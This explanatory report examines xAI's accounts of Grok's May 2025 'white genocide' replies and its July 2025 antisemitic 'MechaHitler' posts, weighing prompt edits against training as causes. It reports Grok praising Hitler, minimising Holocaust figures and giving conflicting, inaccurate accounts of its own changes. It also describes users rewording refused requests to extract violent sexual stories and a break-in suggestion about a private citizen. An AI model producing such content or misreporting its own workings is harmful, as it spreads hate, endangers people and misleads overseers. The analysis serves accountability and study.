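# xAI's explanations of Grok's antisemitic and conspiratorial outputs in 2025

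## How Grok's answers are produced

Grok is an AI chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 its public account on X, Musk's social network, answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that there is an organised campaign to kill white farmers there. In July the same account praised Adolf Hitler and embraced the name "MechaHitler". Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, collects examples of both. Each time, xAI blamed the model's instructions rather than its training. It attributed the May remarks to an unauthorised change to the prompt. It attributed the July posts to old instructions that a code update had switched back on, in a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*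 (2025).

Musk has pitched Grok, which launched in November 2023, as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning, and Czopek describes programmers working under Musk's direction to remove "woke ideology" from its replies. To do this, a company can retrain the model or add a sentence to its prompt, and the results can look alike to users. Telling the two methods apart requires some knowledge of how Grok produces an answer.

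### The reply bot and the private app

People use Grok in two main ways. One is a private app, also available as a tab inside X, that works like ChatGPT. The other is the reply bot, the public @grok account on X. Any user can tag it under a post, often with a question as short as "is this true?", and it answers in the thread. The answer typically appears within seconds, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026).

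*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) dates the reply bot's arrival on X to 7 March 2025, two months before the first episode began. In the paper's sample of 169,137 exchanges from the following weeks, 79.8% of requests were replies inside existing threads, and politics was the most common topic. So the bot usually answers in the middle of somebody else's argument, with that argument as part of its input. Wack and Warren cite a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025. At that volume, even rare failures will occur, and some users are trying hard to cause them.

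The two services can behave quite differently. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) noted in *No, Grok, No*, a commentary from the week of the July posts, that by all reports only the public bot had gone wrong. If both services were running the same underlying model (the trained network without the prompts and tools around it), the difference must have come from those prompts and tools. This is only a modest point in xAI's favour, because it assumes that the services shared a model and because private conversations leave no public record to search.

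### One reply from start to finish

When someone tags @grok under a post about crime figures and asks whether the figures are right, most of the work that goes into the answer was done months earlier.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists public internet data, data from third parties, data from users or contractors, and data that xAI generated itself, with some filtering before training. The reply bot ran on Grok 3 in both episodes, and Grok 4 came out on 9 July, so the card is only a guide to the earlier model. xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives a figure of more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for that 2026 model. A model trained on this much writing can continue a physics lecture or a neo-Nazi forum thread, depending on which one its input resembles.

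Post-training narrows that range. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* describes the usual procedure. The developer writes down the values it wants the model to have, people and AI systems turn that document into thousands of questions with good and bad answers, and further training shifts the model towards the good answers. This often takes weeks or months. xAI reports using supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters, automatic checks or other models score highly. The resulting model is an enormous set of numbers, with no line that an engineer could find and delete, so changing what it learned generally takes another training run.

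A company with two trained versions of a model can swap one for the other in minutes, so a sudden change in behaviour does not by itself rule out training as the cause.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary text, that the developer places before a user's message each time the model runs. An employee can rewrite it in minutes. In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said that the employee had not asked anyone first, and that xAI "immediately reverted" the change (Fortune, 2025) once users pointed it out.

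xAI has leaned heavily on this layer. For Grok 4 it described explicit instructions in the system prompt as its primary safeguard against tendencies such as dishonesty and political bias. By November, in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company was reporting that it trained the model for honesty and against flattery. The published figures got worse all the same. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the dishonesty rate was 0.43 for Grok 4 and 0.49 for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. The rate of sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken suggestion, went from 0.07 to 0.19. These are different models and the comparison is rough. Still, a chatbot that owes much of its good behaviour to its prompt is vulnerable to edits, and if Grok 3 was like Grok 4 in this respect, a careless change could have removed a restraint as easily as it added a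 bad instruction.

The system prompt can vary from one answer to the next. xAI keeps prompts for the chat assistant and the reply bot on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The one that AI Futures Project reprinted in May 2025 is a template with conditional lines. For example, the line about searching the web is left out when search is off. Code fills in the template, fetches the thread, and adds any posts and web pages that a search returns. Together these form the context, the text that the model reads before it answers. A programmer can therefore alter the instructions without rewording them, by changing which lines the code includes. xAI described an accident of roughly this sort in July.

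Much of the context Grok uses to produce an answer comes from strangers. Mowshowitz warns that messages to Grok can carry invisible instructions, so a screenshot of a shocking reply may not show everything that led to it. Web searches can also lead to harmful answers without anyone intending it. A week after the Hitler posts, xAI found that when a user asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI adjusted the prompts to fix this, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded on 15 July.

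The model produces the reply one token at a time. At each step, it uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the context for the next step. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers on different runs, so one failed attempt to reproduce a reply proves little. Each token also depends on those before it, so a reply that starts in the voice of a bigot will most likely continue that way. Mowshowitz suspects that something like this happened in July.

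Last, a filter may stop the exchange. The filters described in the Grok 4 card screen requests, rejecting those that involve biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, among other categories. The card does not list hate speech. After the May episode, xAI promised a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems had missed, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. This suggests that some automatic check on answers already existed. Yet on 8 July the Grok account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Adding a filter does not change the model behind it. A company can switch on an existing filter in minutes, though a new one may need its own training.

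### Trigger and disposition

A water pipe bursts on the first night of hard frost, while the neighbours' pipes survive the same cold. The frost explains the timing, but the pipe would not have burst without a weak joint. A householder who mentions only the weather is telling the truth but leaving out the weak joint, which a buyer would want to know about.

A chatbot's behaviour can depend on both a trigger, which is a change that sets the behaviour off at a particular time, and a disposition, which is a tendency that training has left in the model. xAI's two explanations are about triggers. They could both be correct without settling whether training had made Grok unusually susceptible to them.

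According to xAI, the May edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A model that follows its prompt would give that response without any special leaning toward it. The three lines that xAI blamed in July told Grok to be blunt, match the tone of the post and be engaging, but they did not mention Jews or Hitler. Something else must have contributed to Grok's praise of Hitler, which could be the thread, the search results or the model itself.

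### Four checks on a claim that "the prompt did it"

1. Does the timing fit?
2. Does the behaviour stop when someone removes the suspect lines?
3. Can people outside the company reproduce it?
4. Would the same prompt do this to another model?

Timing is easy to check because posts carry timestamps and edits usually leave records, but it is weak evidence of cause because companies seldom change one thing at a time. In the first nine days of July 2025, xAI announced an improved Grok, edited its published prompts, made the code update that it later blamed for Grok's outputs, and released Grok 4.

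Removing one part of a system at a time reveals more about what each part does, provided that nothing else changes. Engineers call this test an ablation, and xAI said that it ran several in July. An emergency repair is a much poorer test, because a company in the middle of a scandal has good reason to delete prompt lines, tighten filters and pause the bot all at once, and afterwards nobody can tell which step worked.

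Outsiders can try to reproduce Grok's answers without relying on xAI by paying for access to a model and pasting in a prompt, but they rarely have the full context that the reply bot had. In July they did not even have all of the prompt's wording. Willison could not find one of the lines that xAI blamed, about not being afraid to offend, anywhere in the history of the company's published prompts.

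A claim could pass all of these tests and still establish only what triggered the outputs. Judging whether Grok was already disposed to produce them requires comparing it with other models, and commentators disagreed from the start about how much a small prompt change can do. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, reports Ian Bicking's objection that it was "very credulous" to blame a system prompt update, because a tweak of that kind cannot push other models into Nazism. Willison added that if it did push Grok there, that reflected a looser approach to safety at xAI than at other developers. Mowshowitz was equally confident that the line then under suspicion, which encouraged "politically incorrect" claims, would have done nothing like this to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. But Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence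 can fundamentally change how these systems respond. All of them commented before xAI named the lines it blamed, and they drew on experience rather than reporting a test. Their views may be compatible, since the same sentence could affect some models much more than others.

### Why Grok's own account is weak evidence

In both episodes, users asked Grok to explain its outputs. In May, it produced what looked like a secret instruction to accept "white genocide" as real and to bring it up even when answering unrelated questions. AI Futures Project reprinted the text with a footnote warning that it might be a hallucination. Mowshowitz collected two answers from July that are hard to reconcile. In one, Grok wrote that there had been no code change "for bias". In the other, reported by the X user Will Stancil, it said Musk had tweaked it so that it could "call out patterns in Ashkenazi surnames".

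Grok's explanations of its own outputs come from the same process as its other replies. A model has no record of the changes its developer has made to it. It draws on its training data, which stops months earlier, and its context, which during a scandal may include search results full of other people's theories about what happened. Models can often copy out instructions in their context, so an extracted prompt deserves some attention, especially if the same wording appears in many separate conversations. A model's explanation of why it wrote something deserves less, because the causes are not written down anywhere it can read.

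Research on introspection mostly supports this caution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds mixed evidence and concludes that any capacity models have for observing their own states is "narrow, unreliable, and dependent on the experimental setup". In one experiment it reviews, researchers planted hints to the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. Grok's case is similar, because the question is whether some text in the context changed the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results, in which models described their own states accurately, though not consistently. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), leading questions are also a problem because models may be biased towards confirming a hypothesis whatever is going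 on inside them. Asking Grok whether Musk tampered with it is a leading question of this kind.

Grok's later explanations were no more reliable. When X suspended its account in August 2025, Grok gave several conflicting reasons, including bugs and its comments on Gaza, VICE reported. Musk said, accurately, that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". In January 2026 news outlets treated Grok's "admission" of lapses over sexualised images as a sign that a fix was under way. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) pointed out that the images were still appearing five days later and that there was no evidence that xAI had changed anything.

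xAI posted its July apology from the Grok account, which otherwise posts almost only the model's output. A sentence from @grok may therefore be a company statement, for which someone is accountable, or generated text. Even careful readers disagree about which it is. Czopek attributes the announcement about banning hate speech to Grok, while Mowshowitz treats it as the official response.

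## The May 2025 "white genocide" replies and xAI's explanation

### The February precedent

xAI had already blamed a prompt edit for one political embarrassment before Grok began bringing up South Africa. In February 2025, about a week after Grok 3's release, an X user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of its system prompt, VentureBeat reported. The prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who led its engineering, replied on X that the employee responsible had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

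Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Babuschkin also wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point". Babuschkin thought the system had worked as it should, because users could read the prompt and had caught the line. But Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review.

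Outsiders read the line and xAI confirmed it, so there is little doubt about the trigger in this case. It is less clear what happened after xAI removed the line. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), in April tests Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also using other controls, such as fine-tuning. That is possible, but there are more ordinary explanations. Grok searches the web, where the material on this question had changed since February, and xAI may have updated the model for unrelated reasons. When someone called for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin answered "Good point", which neither confirms nor denies that xAI was using them.

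### The replies of 14 May

On 14 May, an X user asked the Grok reply bot how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok said it had done so twice since 2020, then added a paragraph about whether "white genocide" in South Africa was real. Another user asked it to explain a post by Pope Leo XIV in "Fortnite terms", referring to the video game. Grok gave advice about dropping weapons and building a base, then ended by discussing attacks on white farmers. Nolan and Smith (2025) reproduced both replies in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*.

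A search of the Grok account's posts for "genocide" or "Boer" returned dozens, possibly hundreds, of similar cases, according to Ars Technica's *xAI’s Grok suddenly can’t stop bringing up “white genocide” in South Africa* (2025). "Boer" here means a white farmer, and the posts repeatedly mentioned "Kill the Boer", an old anti-apartheid song.

Users who pointed out that an answer was off topic got an apology and then more about South Africa. When asked "you ok?", Grok replied that it was functioning fine, conceded that its recent off-topic answers were "not ideal", and spent two sentences on South Africa. If the cause was a standing instruction or the model itself, an apology could not fix the problem, because the cause would still be there for the next message.

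The replies varied more in opinion than in topic. The New York Times' *Employee’s Change Caused xAI’s Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics* (2025) described Grok as falsely insisting that a genocide was under way, but many replies were vaguer. In the HBO answer, Grok said that courts and experts attributed the attacks to general crime, then declared itself sceptical of "both narratives". In an answer about the baseball player Gunnar Henderson, it said there was no conclusive evidence of genocide. At the other extreme, The Daily Beast quoted a reply in which Grok told a user to distrust "mainstream denials" and recommended "voices like Musk".

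Most reports describe an episode of a few hours. If xAI's start time of about 3:15 AM Pacific is right, it lasted longer, because that is 6:15 AM in New York and the Times reported that users noticed the pattern on Wednesday afternoon. The episode was over by Thursday, when Grok told Nolan and Smith that the claim of white genocide was "widely debunked" and that no credible evidence supported it.

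Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that many of the replies were deleted. Anyone studying the episode now has to rely largely on screenshots and archived copies, which probably overrepresent the funniest and worst examples.

### Guesses at the hidden instruction

While Grok was still giving these replies, Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" The answer began, "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial", according to Newsday (2025). It reads as if "this" referred to a claim about South Africa already in Grok's context, which is roughly what one would expect if somebody had put such a claim in the system prompt.

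Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and made a mistake, so it appeared far more often than intended. Chatbot answers usually vary from one run to the next, but these repeated nearly identical points.

In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta suggested that xAI was simply putting a block of text about South Africa in front of users' questions. Guzdial argued that a subtler change to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but said xAI might instead have fine-tuned Grok on new examples and overdone it, so that the model applied what it had learned everywhere.

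In 2024 Anthropic released a version of its chatbot Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, though no prompt told it to. Its engineers had found the parts of the network that represented the bridge and amplified them. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Guzdial's argument from irrelevance is therefore not decisive, because a crude change inside a model can also make it go off topic. The argument from haste is better, because Anthropic's method took far more work than typing a sentence into a prompt, and whoever altered Grok does not seem to have tried the result on even a handful of ordinary questions.

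The most detailed clue was a secret instruction that Grok seemed to reveal, to accept "white genocide" as real and raise it even in unrelated answers. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, shared a version that Grok presented as "verbatim". The passage quoted in Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* also instructed Grok to treat farm attacks and "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated, and to acknowledge that the matter was complex.

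This text would explain much of the public replies' content, since they also bring up the farm attacks, the song and the issue's complexity where these are irrelevant. Some of the replies on X also stated that Grok had been "instructed to accept white genocide as real", in wording close to Tufekci's version. But Grok could read X, and Futurism noted that it was citing users' posts and media reports as evidence of tampering. It could have pieced together a plausible instruction from the widely discussed replies.

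Grok also gave other explanations. One answer, printed in Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025), blamed a fine-tuning update that had given the topic too much weight. Another, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Musk’s Grok giving unsolicited comments about ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* (2025), gave the cause as "a misalignment in my training data". When CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the idea, Grok answered no. Grok's answers can therefore be quoted in support of either the training explanation or the prompt explanation. The Tufekci text deserves more weight than these answers because it matches the public replies in several details, but it is not a confirmed copy of the instruction.

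### xAI's statement

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then posted an explanation from its company account on the evening of Thursday 15 May, US time. That was already 16 May in Europe, and some reports give the later date.

According to the text in VentureBeat, "an unauthorized modification was made" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which xAI said violated its internal policies and core values. xAI did not name the topic. It said it had conducted a thorough investigation and that the change had circumvented its existing code review process for prompts. Such a process normally requires a second person to approve an edit before it goes live.

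xAI promised three measures, which IT-Online quoted from the company. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review and comment on every change. It would add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers.

These measures are based on the assumption that the prompt was the problem, and some would have helped more than others on 14 May. A stricter review process could have prevented the edit if it also applied to whoever made the edit. A monitoring team could have shortened the episode. Publishing prompts is less effective against this kind of change, because someone can edit the live prompt without updating the public copy. The dated record can partly show whether the published prompts matched the live ones. xAI did not publish the altered prompt that it blamed, so outsiders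 could read only the instructions that it considered normal.

In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta (2025) called for companies to publish their prompts, disclose manual changes to a model's behaviour after training, and keep audit trails of its outputs. xAI promised only to publish its prompts. If it had later changed Grok's politics by retraining it, xAI's three measures would not have required it to tell anyone.

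### The Holocaust answers

On the Thursday, after the South Africa replies had died down, an X user asked Grok how many Jews were killed in the Holocaust. Grok cited "mainstream sources" for the figure of six million, then said it was sceptical of such figures because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide. The Independent (2025) pointed out that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes gross minimisation of the number of victims.

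In the earliest reports, it was Grok, not xAI, that blamed its Holocaust answer on the same unauthorised change. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) says Grok gave this explanation on Friday when a user asked why it had been sceptical. The Independent also attributed it to the chatbot. Many people nevertheless came to believe that the explanation was xAI's, and one news report, *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, says so directly. The Guardian's report of 19 May shows how the confusion could arise. Its headline was *Musk's AI firm blames error for its Holocaust scepticism* (Kassam, 2025), but the text said that the chatbot had blamed a "programming error". On the same day, The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether there was any connection.

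The July *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) mentions a statement by xAI immediately after describing the Holocaust answer. But the company statement quoted in early reports, dated 15 May, does not mention the Holocaust. Grok's own answers also conflicted with each other. In one that Futurism (2025) quoted, it maintained that its response had been "nuanced, not skeptical". This looks like generated text rather than a company position, so the only evidence linking the Holocaust answer to the 14 May change is Grok's own output.

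The timing also makes it less likely that the rogue instruction caused Grok's Holocaust answer. If xAI had already removed the instruction, it was no longer in Grok's context when Grok answered the question. The Decoder suggested that the answer might still have been a side effect, since the altered prompt reportedly encouraged scepticism of mainstream narratives. That would be possible if some servers were still using the altered prompt, but nobody has shown that they were.

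A simpler possible explanation is the prompt that xAI published on GitHub on Thursday, which told Grok, "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The New York Times found other similarly skeptical answers. Grok put the odds at 60 to 70 percent that the 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump had been wholly or partly staged. Asked for biographical details about the actor Timothée Chalamet, it warned that mainstream sources on his career might be pushing a narrative.

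If those lines were responsible, the Holocaust answer came from instructions that xAI had approved, and the unauthorised edit does not excuse it. But the lines would not fully explain the answer. A person told to be sceptical of the media would not normally start by doubting the Holocaust. The instruction left Grok to decide where scepticism was reasonable, and that decision depended partly on what it had learned about evidence in training.

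### How well a prompt change fits

xAI's explanation holds up well for the South Africa replies themselves. The timing appears to fit, though the exact start time comes only from the company. One topic appeared suddenly across unrelated conversations and vanished the same day. A quick switch between two trained versions of Grok could also have caused this. But xAI said that one unapproved change had got past its review, and it is much easier to add a few sentences to a prompt without colleagues noticing than to train and deploy a new version of a model. This argument depends on the change having been unauthorised, and the only evidence for that is again xAI's word.

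xAI also reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), but it gave no time for the reversal. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the replies stopped because the old prompt came back, and they do not know what else the company altered on Wednesday. Still, the before-and-after contrast is unusually sharp, since Grok went from raising the subject in answers about baseball to dismissing it when a journalist asked.

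Some evidence from outside the company supports xAI's explanation. Foulds, Feldman and Pan wrote in *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* that independent researchers had produced similar replies by putting an instruction before ordinary questions. The instruction was roughly to always treat the white genocide claims as true and cite "Kill the Boer". They did not name the researchers or say how often this worked. The result shows that a prompt of this kind can cause the behaviour, but it does not prove that a prompt was the cause, because the real wording remains unknown.

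The same instruction would probably have produced similar replies from another company's model if that model followed instructions closely enough, though some models might have refused or mentioned the subject only when it was relevant. If the text that Tufekci obtained is accurate, the instruction included a direction to acknowledge complexity, so Grok may have hedged because it was told to, rather than because its training worked against the instruction.

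### Who made the change

The statement did not identify the person who made the change, give a motive, or explain how one person could get around the review. CNN asked xAI whether it had suspended or dismissed anyone and whether it would name the person, but got no reply before publication. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the statement did not mention consequences for those involved.

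xAI's statement mentioned employees only when it promised that they would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. This implies that an employee was responsible, and the New York Times and Newsday both reported it that way. Gizmodo thought the wording was evasive and suspected that the person was Musk. The phrase "rogue employee," which appears in many later accounts, is not quite xAI's own description. CNN's report attributes it to the company, but the passage it quotes is a reply that Grok wrote under xAI's post.

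There were several reasons for the suspicion. Musk had promoted the idea of a white genocide in South Africa for years and was posting about the country that same week. On Tuesday he shared a video of white crosses along a South African road, commenting "So many crosses". The original poster claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok about this, it corrected the claim, explaining that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. The odd replies began the next day. Platformer had also been first to report that Musk made engineers change X's algorithm in 2023 because a Super Bowl post by Joe Biden had received 29 million views and Musk's only 9 million.

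Commentators joked that Musk was the sort of person to be editing prompts at three in the morning. Gizmodo pointed out that he was travelling in the Middle East with Trump, and that 3:15 AM in California was 1:15 PM in Qatar, where his plane was about to land. This shows only that Musk was probably awake, not that he edited the prompt.

Gizmodo admitted that it had no proof of Musk's involvement and offered another explanation that fits the same facts. Somebody at xAI may have seen Grok contradict Musk in public and decided, without being asked, to tilt it in his favour. The February edit was also made on someone's own initiative, if Babuschkin's account was accurate. But Babuschkin explicitly said then that Musk was not involved, and the May statement contains no such denial. According to DiResta, Musk did not address the episode in the following days and went on posting about South African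 politics and a new character in the video game Diablo. His silence makes the suspicion harder to dismiss, but it falls well short of showing that he changed the prompt or asked anyone else to.

Knowing who was behind the edit would not change the technical diagnosis, since a prompt edit works the same way whoever types it. It would help establish whether the edit was "unauthorized". If a junior employee evaded the rules, extra checks are a sensible remedy. If the owner wanted the change, or staff believed he did, a review process run by his own employees might not have stopped it.

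Former staff have since criticised xAI publicly, without settling the matter. Devin Kim, an engineer who left in September 2025, sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in California in June 2026, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. According to Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian-language summary of the complaint, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, Kim had repeatedly objected that xAI was neglecting safety and worried that Grok might encourage discrimination. The passages quoted in the summary concern the Hitler posts of July rather than the edit of 14 May. Kang (2026) reported in *xAI Safety* that a former xAI engineer testified about Grok's risks at a New York City Council hearing in October. xAI does not appear to have named anyone responsible for the May change.

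## xAI's explanation of the July 2025 antisemitic posts

xAI never named the person behind the May edit. For the July posts it described no culprit at all, only an accident in its own software. That explanation took four days to arrive, and by then the company and Musk had offered others that do not all fit with it.

### What Grok posted on 8 July

Polish users seem to have noticed first. *MechaHitler*, a documentary by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, contrasts Grok's neutral answers about Polish politics on Monday 7 July with the obscenities it was posting by Tuesday morning, Polish time. Notes from Poland (2025) quotes a sexual insult aimed at the wife of the prime minister, Donald Tusk, and a reply calling Tusk's predecessor, Mateusz Morawiecki, a "smartass in a suit". Tusk and Morawiecki belong to rival parties, so Grok was not simply taking one side.

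The exchange that made the news began at about 8 AM Pacific. A troll had used stolen photographs and a Jewish-sounding name to create an X account for an invented woman, Cindy Steinberg, and the account had celebrated the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods. When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, it named the account, called its owner a radical leftist and said of the surname, "every damn time". People post this antisemitic meme about people with Jewish names to suggest that Jews are always to blame. Grok also had its facts wrong. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the screenshot to what looks like its source video, posted on TikTok in 2021, and the woman in it appears to have no connection to the account.

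Far-right users soon joined in. Under a post by Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab, someone asked Grok which 20th-century figure would be best suited to dealing with "this problem", meaning Jews, and Grok named Hitler. Czopek records a follow-up in which Grok wrote approvingly of rounding people up and sending them to camps. Members of Congress wrote in the letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

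A user supplied the name "MechaHitler", which belongs to a character in the video game Wolfenstein. Mowshowitz thought it was a bit of a stretch to say that Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler, since the user had apparently pushed it to choose between that name and another. But he also thought no other chatbot would have fallen for such a weak trick.

Users asked Grok for violent sexual stories about Will Stancil, a liberal activist. Grok refused at first but complied after users reworded their requests, and later suggested a way to break into his home. Stancil told Harwell and Tiku, in *Grok's Nazi tirade sparks debate*, that it was like a public figure publishing "hundreds and hundreds of grotesque stories about a private citizen". Grok also posted sexual remarks about Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, who resigned the next morning without giving a reason.

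Governments reacted within a day. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content for insulting President Erdogan, modern Turkey's founder Atatürk, and religious values. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, according to Malay Mail (2025).

Grok behaved this way only in some conversations. It praised Hitler when users baited it, then called him a genocidal monster when they followed up. Mowshowitz noted that it was still telling people that Trump had gutted the National Weather Service and that this had caused deaths. Some variation is normal in a chatbot, but it also fits an explanation in which the surrounding thread strongly influenced each reply.

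### From "training" to "a system prompt regression"

At around 6 PM Eastern on the Tuesday, a reply from Grok described its earlier posts as "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". This is weak evidence that xAI had already replaced the model, because it was an ordinary reply from the bot.

About an hour later, another post said that xAI was removing the inappropriate posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on ...". It added that, thanks to X's users, the company could "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved". According to a timeline xAI gave later, the bot had lost its ability to answer in text about 45 minutes before this post appeared, so a person rather than the bot very probably wrote it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) treated it as the company's statement.

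This first statement promised a filter and more training, and did not mention the prompt. Mowshowitz was scathing, writing that "none of this works that way". Complaints from users can help a company find a fault quickly, but they do not retrain the model. Whoever wrote the statement may have used "model" and "training" loosely, for the bot as a whole. Taken literally, the words contradict what xAI said four days later.

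xAI was also changing the prompt that day. NPR reported that on Tuesday it removed a line, added over the weekend, that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Many outsiders suspected that line, and its removal suggests that xAI did too. It was not one of the lines that the company eventually blamed.

On Wednesday 9 July, Musk gave his own explanation, saying that "Grok was too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially". Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) and Czopek both report this as a post on X, but PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* places it in the livestream that launched Grok 4.

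Musk's remark doesn't explain why Grok was too compliant. A chatbot may be too compliant because raters rewarded agreement during post-training, or because someone instructed it to go along with whatever it reads. The remark also shifts some of the responsibility onto users, which is fair for the question under Torba's post and the stories about Stancil, where people were plainly trying to get something vile. It is less fair for the Steinberg reply, which began with a request to identify someone, and for the Nazi references that Engadget reported came without any prompting. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Harwell and Tiku that the bigger question was whether the posts resulted from mass prodding or from instructions that were biased and flawed all along.

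Musk later blamed "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok into saying crazy things". A regression is a software fault that appears when an update breaks something that used to work. Unlike the earlier explanation, this one gave a reason for Grok's compliance, a fault in its system prompt. The 80,000 Hours documentary concludes that xAI had found the cause by 10 July.

Musk's two remarks and xAI's later account could all be true if an update introduced bad instructions that made Grok too willing to follow its users. It is not suspicious in itself for an explanation to become more specific as an investigation proceeds. Only the 8 July mention of training is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

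In the meantime, outsiders had to guess at the cause. Harwell and Tiku listed possible causes at every stage, from the original training material to the written instructions. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly put an early version of Grok 4 behind the reply bot, but could not be sure because the company had said so little. xAI later ruled out such a change of model.

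### The account of 12 July

The apology appeared on the Grok account late on Friday 11 July in California, which was already Saturday on the East Coast. Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that xAI switched the reply bot back on as it posted the explanation. Maginative judged from the text, in *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), that people had written the apology, and the technical detail makes that hard to doubt.

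Engadget and Willison (2025) reproduced parts of the technical account. A third party's website has a longer copy of the statement by xAI (2025), and the copy matches those excerpts where the two overlap.

xAI dated the fault to about 11 PM Pacific on 7 July, when it updated "an upstream code path" for the reply bot. "Upstream" presumably means the code that assembles the context before the model runs. The update had an unintended effect: the software began adding a set of deprecated instructions to what Grok read. Programmers call code deprecated when they have marked it as obsolete but not yet deleted it. xAI did not say how the update reactivated these instructions. One possibility is that they sat behind a setting which the new code changed by mistake.

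The time xAI gave, 11 PM in California, is consistent with the first complaints, since it was 8 AM in Warsaw. xAI's explanation does not cover everything people objected to that week, because Axios had found Grok repeating an antisemitic trope about Hollywood on 5 July.

In the documentary, an unnamed engineer performs "an unintended action" on live code, whereas xAI's text describes the unintended action as something the software did because of the update. The company mentioned no individual and did not suggest unauthorised meddling, which it had alleged in May.

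The old instructions ran to eleven lines, some of them about content and attitude. Grok was to bring in any related news or backstory, avoid obvious reactions, joke where appropriate, speak bluntly, and be truth-seeking and "maximally based" ("based" is internet slang for holding unfashionable opinions without apology). It was also to distrust mainstream authority and the media, and never to promise users to do something for them. The remaining lines came under the heading of formatting. Grok was to match the tone of the post, sound human, leave out links, admit when it was guessing and answer in the language of the post.

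The two sentences on scepticism in this prompt are identical to those in the prompt that xAI published in May. At least part of what the company called deprecated had therefore been official policy less than two months earlier. The documentary calls this a shelved prompt that was never supposed to be released, which cannot be true of all of it.

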